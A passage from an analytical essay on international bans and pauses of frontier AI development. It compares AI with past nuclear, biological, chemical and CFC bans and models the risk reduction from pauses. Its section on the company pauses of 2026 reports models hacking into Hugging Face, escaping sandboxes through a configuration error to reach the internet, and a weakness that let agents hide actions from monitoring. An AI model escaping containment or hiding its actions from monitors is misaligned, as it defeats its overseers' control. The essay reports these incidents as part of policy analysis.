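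The paper expresses uncertainty about which approach is safer, but notes that it is easier to start with few chips and add more later than to build thousands of data centres and then persuade their owners to destroy them.

A ban like the MIRI draft would hold back both chips and methods, so much less would build up that could later be used for a rapid advance. Some capacity would remain, because owners could keep existing chips to run existing models. A state that left the agreement could expel the inspectors and switch its declared data centres to training within days. But it would have the chips that existed when the ban began, not 100 or 10,000 times as many.

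### Dismantling the chips

A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion proposed that the United States, its allies and China destroy many of their AI chips, the factories that make them, and the most advanced lithography machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams so that knowledge of how to build the machines faded. If the agreement then failed, the participant expected countries to need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again, which would leave time to negotiate another agreement.

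Dismantling AI chips removes nearly all the hardware available for rapid AI development, but it also removes the better-equipped rivals that are supposed to keep a small covert project in check. The AI Futures Project replied that a project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, but might gain a large one in a world that had dismantled its chips. With that many H100s, it could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in about five months, when nobody else could train anything comparable. The AI Futures Project imagines such a project in 2040, using methods 10 to 100 times as efficient as those of 2030. The project is only a few years from automating AI research, while governments are still arguing about how to restart development safely.

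The participant was less worried about covert projects. Governments that had blown up their own chip industry would have shown that they were afraid of AI, and would probably not want to run a covert project. If a government did run one, spies would have an over 70 percent chance of discovering it, and other governments would probably bomb it. Most of the project's chips would also fail after about five years, with no factory to replace them. The failure rates in Meta's Llama 3 training run suggest that the chips would fail more slowly than that.

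Another participant objected that fear does not remove the incentive to cheat, because each government would still gain some power by going slightly beyond even a very low agreed limit on AI. The proposer answered that countries sometimes keep their promises even when breaking them would benefit them. That is true, but it gives little assurance when a few hidden buildings could matter so much.

The AI Futures Project thinks dismantling is plausibly as good as Plan A or better, and does not think its model of covert projects settles the matter. Much depends on how governments would use the time. Under Plan A, they would have many advanced systems to help with safety research and defend against an evader, but they would also have the means to cause a sudden disaster if the deal failed. After dismantling, they would have few such systems and would rely on slower human work. The choice therefore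 depends partly on whether an open collapse of the agreement is more likely than a covert project that nobody finds.

### When a ban is only as strong as its weakest link

The ban must succeed every time if takeoff is fast on little hardware and the resulting system can defeat everyone else without first building industry. Any group with a modest number of chips could then make the ban useless within days, however much restraint others showed. Even if a fast takeoff isn't possible on so little hardware now, falling compute needs could eventually make it possible.

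If a fast takeoff requires an enormous amount of compute, small groups would not matter much, but any government with large data centres could be decisive on its own. The ban would therefore depend on the least reliable of those few governments. Limiting their chips before they sign, and keeping the limit in place, would do more good than searching for small private clusters.

If takeoff takes years even for a well-equipped project, or if a finished system needs a visible build-up of factories and robots, an evader succeeds in stages, and other governments have a chance to interrupt each one. If they have a constant 5 percent chance of discovering a four-year project each month and need six months to respond, they would find it in time in about 88 percent of cases. Enforcement under these conditions is more like a total effort, in which every seized cluster, informant and month of delay improves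 the odds. A 15-day takeoff, however, would be over before governments could respond once it had begun.

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so no government can know in advance which of these problems it faces. The critics' fourth premise is therefore unproven, but governments cannot safely dismiss it. The premise is weakest for copies of existing models, stronger for systems that can automate research, and strongest for a superintelligence that needs few chips and no factories.

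## Earlier bans that leaked

Nobody has yet tried to enforce a ban on AI development, but governments have restricted nuclear weapons and banned biological weapons, chemical weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer. Somebody evaded each of these four restrictions, but the violations did not make them worthless.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, in *The President's News Conference*, John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 countries with the bomb. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

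Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the first five countries to test nuclear weapons may keep them, and all other members promise not to acquire any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it has since assembled about 60 warheads.

Treaty members have also cheated. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* lists Iraq, Libya, Iran, Syria and North Korea. According to Baute's *Timeline IRAQ* (2004), Iraq's secret programme went undetected for a decade. At the time, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked the sites and materials that a country had declared. Outsiders learned only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 that it had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The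 IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb, and Iraq may have been less than a year from a test.

The IAEA then began looking for undeclared sites as well, and in 1997 it approved a stronger inspection agreement, which CSIS says 133 countries have since concluded. The agency still largely missed a secret facility in Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007. Libya admitted its programme in 2003 and gave it up. Of the five countries known to have cheated, only North Korea has built a bomb so far, although stopping Iraq took a war and stopping Syria took an air strike.

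Iran's case is still open. Since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran has not let IAEA inspectors into the bombed sites, and the agency cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent needed for a bomb. In September 2026 the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. New sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

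Comparing Kennedy's 25 countries with today's nine exaggerates what the treaty achieved. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) shows that most forecasts of the time were too pessimistic because analysts asked whether a country could build a bomb and paid too little attention to whether it wanted one. A month before Kennedy spoke, his defence secretary had named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did, though South Africa later dismantled its bombs. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not, and American protection gave several of them a reason to do without.

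Researchers have tried to separate the treaty's effect from such causes. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The most careful study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. It estimated the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

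That is a reduction of more than four-fifths, but the treaty may not have caused all of it. Countries choose whether to join, and those that don't want a bomb have little reason to refuse. Fuhrmann and Lupu adjusted for this as far as their data allowed, but a government that secretly wants a bomb will try to look like one that doesn't. The treaty probably caused a good part of the reduction, though nobody can say how much.

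### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took formal custody of the treaty, but it violated the ban from the day the treaty came into force in 1975. Its weapons programme included Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories and factories created in the early 1970s, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

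In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), Matthew Meselson and colleagues traced the outbreak to the military site by mapping where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

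Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Although the programme had tens of thousands of staff, most of its work stayed secret for 14 years after the treaty took effect, so informants might not quickly expose a large covert AI project either.

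The convention gave inspectors no right of access and still has no standing system of verification. Negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001. Daley blames ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial secrets, but also the technology itself, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon.

The Biological Weapons Convention has few clear achievements. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks before the convention came into force. No government is known to have used such weapons on a large scale in war since then, but armies had other reasons to avoid them, because germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops. The convention did make the weapons illegitimate, so a government that wants them has to hide them and cannot openly test them, train troops to use them or threaten anyone with them. The US State Department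 nevertheless says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023, the OPCW had verified that members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared, but its inspectors could count only the stocks that governments showed them.

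Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. It joined within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Reports of attacks with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, began the following spring. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held the Syrian government responsible. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites connected with chemical weapons in Syria, far more than his government had declared.

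Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes, in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after coming into contact with the discarded poison. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies it. Outsiders had known about Novichok since 1992, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, described it publicly. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not add the agents to their list of controlled chemicals until 2019.

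Washington and Moscow would have destroyed some of their chemical weapons even without the treaty, since they had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. The inspectors gave other countries a reason to believe that the destruction was happening. The clearest gain was in Syria, where the treaty, backed by a threat, removed 1,300 tonnes during a civil war. Assad's forces kept enough to go on killing people, but they would otherwise have had far more.

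### CFC-11

Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end nearly all production of it by 2010. Scientists can check compliance without anyone's permission, because the gas spreads through the atmosphere and stations worldwide measure its concentration.

Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was still falling, but about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but those leaks should have been shrinking, so someone was probably making new CFC-11.

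In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how the wind had carried the gas. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency meanwhile approached Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used the banned gas, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

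China began a campaign of inspections. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (Montzka et al., 2021) reports that emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes in a year, to about the level of 2008–2012. The violation had gone unreported for about six years and largely ended within two years of its discovery. Montzka and colleagues expected limited lasting damage to the ozone layer if the decline continued, although foam made with the illegal CFC-11 will go on leaking it for decades.

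Of the four bans, the Montreal Protocol arguably worked best. The United Nations Environment Programme says countries have phased out nearly 99 percent of the substances it controls. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues, in which production of these substances grew by 3 percent a year instead, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The simulation somewhat overstates the protocol's effect, because the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and other countries would probably have acted as the damage became obvious. Most companies lost little by complying because they could buy substitutes.

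### How AI compares

The table compares the four cases with AI on the features that did most to decide how much leaked.

| | Visible facilities | Scarce inputs | Ease of copying | Harm from a single violation | Profit from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Often | Yes: enriched uranium or plutonium | Low | Up to the loss of cities, if used | Little money, much security |
| Biological weapons | Rarely | Few | High: microbes multiply | Possibly an epidemic | Little |
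| Chemical weapons | Sometimes | Few | Moderate | Up to thousands of deaths | Little |
| CFC-11 | Rarely, but the gas is detectable | None | High: a known process | Very small | Modest savings |
| Advanced AI | Large data centres only | Yes: advanced chips | Very high for software | Disputed, up to extinction | Very large |

Visible facilities and scarce inputs make a ban on AI easier to enforce. Inspectors have had a better record with nuclear weapons than with biological weapons, mainly because enriching uranium takes special equipment and years of work. Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect, as long as training takes thousands of chips from a handful of manufacturers. Daley places AI between missile silos, which satellites can photograph, and biotechnology, which can be hidden within legitimate industry, because a large cluster of chips is easy to see but it is hard to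 tell what the chips are used for.

The similarity between nuclear controls and an AI ban may not last. A bomb needs roughly as much uranium today as it did in 1970, so nuclear inspectors still search for the same quantities. But the compute needed for a given AI capability falls several-fold a year, so inspectors enforcing an AI ban would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

AI models are easy to copy, which makes a ban harder to maintain. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Libya also got a bomb design but never enriched the uranium for it. North Korea did build a bomb, but that did not give anyone else one. A stolen AI model would work as soon as the thief loaded it onto suitable servers, so one successful violation could quickly lead to many.

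Profit would also make a ban on AI harder to enforce. Chinese foam makers broke the law to save a little on materials, and a better AI model would be worth far more than cheap foam. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas points out that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. But he warns that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing to sell along the way. AI companies can sell nearly every improvement. A ban would remove much of this incentive for companies, since few customers would buy openly from a criminal supplier, but a government could still use a banned model itself.

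CNAS (2022) judges an absolute ban on military AI likely infeasible because the technology is so widely available. The main proposals for banning superintelligence avoid part of this problem by leaving existing models in use, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves chlorine on sale. But an evader can exploit such an exception, as Assad's forces did when they used chlorine as a weapon.

### If one violation had been fatal

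All four bans could survive violations because the world could survive them too. North Korea's 60 warheads are dangerous, but they do not stop the NPT from restraining other countries. The Soviet germ programme never caused an epidemic abroad, and a few years of illegal foam production will do limited damage to the ozone layer. AI may be different. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, while a nuclear weapon is an instrument that can do none of these things.

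If any evader's first success were fatal, an AI ban would have to work every time. By that standard, none of the four earlier bans would have lasted five years. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, four years after the NPT took effect, and Israel probably had a bomb before then. New CFC-11 appeared within about three years of the 2010 deadline. The Soviet Union was already violating the biological convention when it came into force, and Syria already had chemical weapons when the chemical convention took effect.

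These bans leaked partly because India, Israel and Syria had not joined the relevant treaties. A ban that kept chips from outsiders would hinder them more than the NPT hindered India. The record is much better among countries that accepted nuclear inspections. According to CSIS, none has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards, and North Korea tested its first bomb 36 years after the treaty took effect.

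Inspectors found in 1992 that North Korea's account of its plutonium was inconsistent, so other governments had 14 years' warning before the first test and still failed to prevent it. An AI project might leave them only months, so the six years that passed before anyone reported the new CFC-11 emissions would be far too long. Daley observes that if inspectors discover a prohibited training run only after somebody has copied the finished model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

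The four cases cannot show that humanity would survive a violation of an AI ban, because if the first violation of a ban had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it. Inspectors in these cases also knew what to look for because the banned things already existed, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence.

Earlier bans can show whether a ban reduces the number of attempts, which matters even if one success would be fatal. In the earlier example, twenty actors each had a 2 percent chance of success a year, and the average wait for the first success was three years. If an AI ban cut each actor's chance of making an attempt by as much as Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate the NPT did, the average wait would rise to about 15 years. The NPT may have had a smaller effect than they estimate, and an AI ban could do worse than the NPT because cheating would be more profitable. Even if the ban only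 halved attempts, the average wait would rise to between five and six years.

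## What a partial slowdown could still achieve

Postponing superintelligence by five or fifteen years would count as success by the later-date standard, but the delay's value would depend on how people used it. If nobody learned anything, the same disaster would come later. If researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, a careful developer might do so before anyone evading the ban, or an evader might at least use the safer methods.

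### What the time is for

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for "capability restraint", meaning deliberate limits on how fast or how far AI advances. At every stage, developers need time to make sure the systems they build next will not destroy humanity. AI systems may do most of this safety research, but they will still need some time. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who admits humanity might need such restraint to survive, and still rules it out, is in effect saying "our plan is to die" for the cases where it is needed.

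Most of this research concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. But delay would also help with dangers that better alignment would not remove. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that current models can design working viral genomes and do much better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Developing a defence against an engineered virus takes far longer than downloading a model. Governments also need people who can judge the risks, and IFP wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year.

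Supporters of delay disagree most about how a ban should end. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide halt lasting until researchers have "justified confidence" that development could resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's scientists could ever reach that confidence, so they want to use the time to enhance human intelligence. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they hope for researchers so capable that they would never, for example, expect an engineering project to finish on time and within budget unless it really would.

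Carlsmith expects that plan to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the techniques, create the enhanced people, and wait for them to do the research at the speed of a biological brain. Enhanced people might also seek power for themselves. Carlsmith would rather have AI systems do much of the alignment research, under rules that let developers take each further step once they can show it is safe.

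Plan A leans the same way. One person who helped write it argues that the amount of useful safety work matters more than the number of years. Ten years of study before anyone invented the transformer might have taught researchers little about today's models. Five years could achieve more if researchers had capable AI systems to help them, studied the kind of AI that developers would later build, and had enough computing power for safer methods that use more of it. The same person guesses that the chance of a very good future is 20 percent without a slowdown, 50 percent with a crude ten-year cap on compute that makes no exception for safety research, and 95 percent with a well-run ten-year version of Plan A. These are one person's guesses about a plan they helped write, but in them even the crude cap more than doubles the chance of a very good future.

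### A year of safety research in numbers

*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, describes a hypothetical period that begins when AI fully automates coding and ends when it surpasses the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Under a safety-case regime, in which independent assessors estimate how much risk each company is creating and the government caps that risk, the chance of a takeover falls to about 40 percent. The paper gives all these numbers "for the sake of example".

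Gan uses them to fit a formula. The hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e⁻ᴴ.

A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39. Gan assumes that a year of safety research multiplies the hazard of every later stage by about 0.36. A one-year pause for safety research therefore reduces H from 1.39 to about 0.49. Models already in use add about 0.02 during the pause, which brings the total to 0.51, a probability of 40 percent.

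Gan chose the 0.36 to make this calculation come out at 40 percent, so the result does not show that a year of safety research would cut the risk that much. The AI Futures Project had given the 40 percent as the result of a particular kind of regulation, and Gan applied it to a pause. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk from systems that do not exist yet.

The formula is more useful for showing how much the result depends on that unknown rate. The table starts from a 75 percent risk, covers several rates and leaves out the small hazard during the delay.

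| Each year of research multiplies later hazard by | Risk after 1 year | Risk after 2 years | Risk after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (Gan's fit) | 39% | 16% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 29% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 59% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 73% | 71% | 66% |

One year of research at Gan's rate would reduce the hazard almost as much as five years of research that cut it by a fifth each year. If researchers learned very little, even a five-year ban would leave most of the hazard in place.

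### If only one country stops

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods discovered in the United States.

Gan takes two inputs from these estimates, the leader's six-month lead and the 12 months a rival would need to catch up if the leader halted. From these, Gan calculates that about 81 percent of the rival's progress at the start comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the rival gets closer, it has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research. The leader can therefore pause for up to 12 months, about twice its lead, before the rival overtakes it.

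The next table gives Gan's estimates of the risk of a global catastrophe under different policies. A country "finishes" when it has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The middle column assumes that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by intervening to stop it. The last column assumes that the danger continues until both have finished.

| Policy | Danger ends when one country finishes | Danger ends when both finish |
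|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader alone spends 5% of its compute on improving AI and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader alone caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader alone uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

A well-timed pause by one country can help a great deal, at least under the assumption in the middle column. But under that same assumption, two of the domestic policies increase the risk, even though they make the leader's own AI safer. Without a rival, the monthly cap would reduce the risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule on older models would reduce it to 68 percent. But both policies slow the leader mainly at the end, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous, so the rival catches up and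 the world has two very dangerous projects instead of one.

This is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which proposed both policies and considers the last stage the most important time to slow down. Gan's result suggests that slowing down then may be good advice only when nobody is close behind. But the increase disappears in the last column, where a race is already almost certain to end in catastrophe. How much a domestic limit helps or harms therefore depends heavily on whether the winner could stop everyone else.

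A country could also gain time by guarding its methods. If ideas spread half as fast, Gan's leader could pause for about 15 months instead of 12, and the risk after its longest safe pause would fall from 29 to 18 percent. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, as tighter chip controls might, would add only about a month and reduce the risk to 24 percent.

### If the United States and China stop

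If both countries pause for 12 months, Gan estimates the risk at 27 percent, barely lower than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. The main advantage of including China is that the pause can continue after the first year. The risk falls to 7 percent at 24 months and 2.3 percent at 36 months, provided that both countries comply and the first to finish removes the remaining danger. The AI Futures Project likewise expects a purely American slowdown to gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

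Carlsmith thinks such an agreement may be easier to reach than people assume. Suppose a government expects a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The government has a reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so the government may prefer to hold back too. The two countries then face a coordination problem rather than a prisoners' dilemma, although a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would still race.

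The United States and China might find it harder to agree on restarting AI development than on stopping it. Within one country, a regulator can read a company's secret research and decide whether its next model is safe, but no equally neutral regulator exists between the two countries. American officials would expect anything they showed an international panel to reach Beijing, and possibly a covert project there. The two governments could share their methods openly, as Plan A proposes, but the leading country would lose much of its advantage if the agreement later collapsed.

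### If nearly everyone stops

A pause by the two leading countries lasts only until somebody else catches up. Carlsmith estimates that if the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, an outsider with 10 percent of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half. A wider ban would help mainly by leaving outsiders with less hardware, which would delay them even if their research was just as good. Catching up would also take them only to where the leaders had stopped, which might still be well short of superintelligence.

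Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps for much longer. He is much less hopeful about decades, because nobody can easily verify that a rival government has no secret research group. The first few years would probably also be the most valuable for alignment, since researchers would make the easier discoveries first.

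However, an organisation strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could abuse that power, particularly if it also controlled the only advanced AI project. This is one of Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint. It applies less to national regulators, who can approve an AI system without owning it, much as aviation regulators approve aircraft without building them.

### The company pauses of 2026

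The few pauses so far have all been short and voluntary. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, according to Fortune (2026). The same month, OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI would slow development of its unreleased Astra model until it had suitable safeguards. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of its cyberattack capabilities. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

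On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It spent the time strengthening its research environments, testing them for weaknesses and extending its monitoring. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3.

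Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. At the end of August, the company said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Some people in the industry credited these pauses to the open letter. One popular commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, called them a possible success for the letter but wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively".

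OpenAI paused for a second time in September after another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During that pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws. One was in Brotli, a compression tool used by much of the web. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, but released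 a new version only after OpenAI disclosed the flaw.

These repairs are the clearest measurable benefit of the pauses. They show that even 11 days can be useful when developers know what to fix. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified those patches.

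No comparable evidence shows that the pauses slowed AI progress overall or made alignment easier. OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted about 25 days in total. Even at Gan's optimistic rate, 25 days of safety research would reduce later hazard by only about 7 percent. The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and when they had done enough.

### Chips that accumulate during a ban

Critics fear that the progress a ban delayed would come all at once when the ban ended. If companies kept buying chips while they were barred from training, they could resume training with far more compute than they had before. The AI Futures Project calls such unused compute "dry tinder".

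In Gan's calculation, compute doubles every six months, so a stage of development that would have taken 18 months at full speed takes about 11 months after a one-year pause and 6.5 months after a two-year pause. People would have less time to notice and correct problems in the most dangerous stage.

Gan nevertheless finds that longer pauses reduce the risk, partly because, in the formula, each increase in capability carries the same danger whether it takes a week or a year, apart from the effect of safety knowledge researchers gain along the way. A faster restart even reduces one part of the hazard, because dangerous models are in use for less time before the country finishes. Someone who thinks speed itself is dangerous, because managers and governments cannot keep up, should expect a smaller benefit than Gan does.

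Governments could avoid the jump by also limiting the number of chips. A training ban might reduce chip purchases anyway, since companies would have less use for new chips, though they would still want some to serve customers. Governments could also end the ban in stages. Carlsmith objects to imagining a single pause after which the race resumes exactly as before, and would keep requiring developers to show that each new level of capability was safe. A staged ending works only if the ban ends by agreement, because nobody may be able to enforce the stages if the ban collapses.

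### Whether careless developers would gain

Kurzweil's old objection that a ban hands the technology to the wrong people is strongest when the ban is voluntary. A company that stops development because it is worried leaves the technology to companies that aren't worried. Carlsmith distinguishes this from "burning a lead", in which a company that is ahead pauses to work on safety and resumes before anyone overtakes it. This gains only as much time as the company was ahead by.

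A law that binds every company in a country removes this problem between those companies but may recreate it between countries. Carlsmith thinks some advocates of a ban have been too reluctant to admit that a slowdown could help an authoritarian government gain lasting military and economic dominance. He does not accept that the risk of extinction makes this risk negligible.

The AI Futures Project replies that racing ahead may not keep the lead either. American companies cannot yet protect their systems against a determined foreign government, so China could steal a superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If the United States slowed development while it improved security, it might have a larger lead when it mattered. A slowdown would also leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to distil. If China came close to overtaking the United States, the United States could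 speed up again, although it would by then have lost most of its lead.

This reply assumes that American officials would know how far behind China was. The people running a covert project would try to hide that, so a country pausing alone would need good intelligence and should plan to use less than its full 12 months.

### The benefits people would lose

A delay would also postpone whatever good superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases. Carlsmith describes Nick Bostrom's 2026 version of this argument. If safe superintelligence could greatly lengthen and improve people's lives, many people alive today who might have benefited would die during a delay. Considering only the interests of people now alive, Bostrom concludes that a delay of a few years might be worthwhile, but usually not one of a decade or more. This conclusion can hold even if the initial risk is 99 percent, because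 it depends on how fast the risk falls.

A simplified version of the comparison shows why. Let r₀ be the risk of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, r₁ the risk if they wait a year, and d the chance that a person dies of something else during that year. Waiting improves that person's chance of living to benefit if

(1 − d) × (1 − r₁) > 1 − r₀.

Bostrom puts the annual death rate, d, at 2.5 percent, reasoning that people have about 40 years left on average. Carlsmith thinks that is too high and uses 0.75 percent, which is about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 10 percent, one year of delay has to reduce it to 7.7 percent at Bostrom's rate, or to 9.3 percent at Carlsmith's. If the risk starts at 75 percent, a fall of less than one percentage point is enough at either rate.

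The argument supports only a limited delay. If the risk started at 75 percent and fell at Gan's rate, waiting would be worthwhile for four years at Bostrom's death rate and five at Carlsmith's. After that, the remaining risk would be too small for another year to reduce it by much.

Carlsmith's main reply is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. For humanity as a whole, Carlsmith replaces the yearly risk of individual death with the yearly risk that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. He assumes this risk is about 0.1 percent. At Gan's rate, that would justify seven years of delay. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk from AI enough to justify the first few years of delay, though perhaps not decades.

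Both calculations assume that only safe superintelligence can reduce the other dangers. But the main proposals would let people keep using existing AI, and many would allow new systems for medicine. Any lives those systems saved would make waiting less harmful. Waiting would do more harm, however, if existing models made pandemics more likely and defences did not improve as fast.

The same reasoning counts against keeping a ban until researchers can prove that superintelligence is safe. If the remaining risk is small and another year of waiting would add more risk from other dangers than it removed, demanding proof could make people less safe.

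### Safety research without new models

A ban on training could also stop the research it was meant to make time for. Some problems may appear only in more capable systems, and findings about today's models may not apply to those systems. If researchers need help from AI systems as good as human experts, a ban that prevents those systems would force them to work more slowly without that help.

Supporters of a strict ban can answer that researchers do not yet understand existing models, which the main proposals leave available. Yudkowsky and Soares would not rely on this kind of research in any case. But for someone who expects AI systems to do most of the research, a ban that holds AI at today's level may give researchers more years with less useful help from AI.

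An exception for safety research would solve this problem but could become a loophole, because much of that research also makes models more capable. To discourage abuse, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, eventually perhaps 25 percent, on research and to publish the results and most of the code. If a company used this share to improve its products, its competitors could use the discoveries for free. The minimum would start at about 5 percent to limit the harm if companies abused the rule.

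Under a ban with exceptions, published research would still help evaders by giving them better methods. A strict ban would deny researchers better models, so governments would have to decide which problem mattered more.

### Redirecting research instead of stopping it

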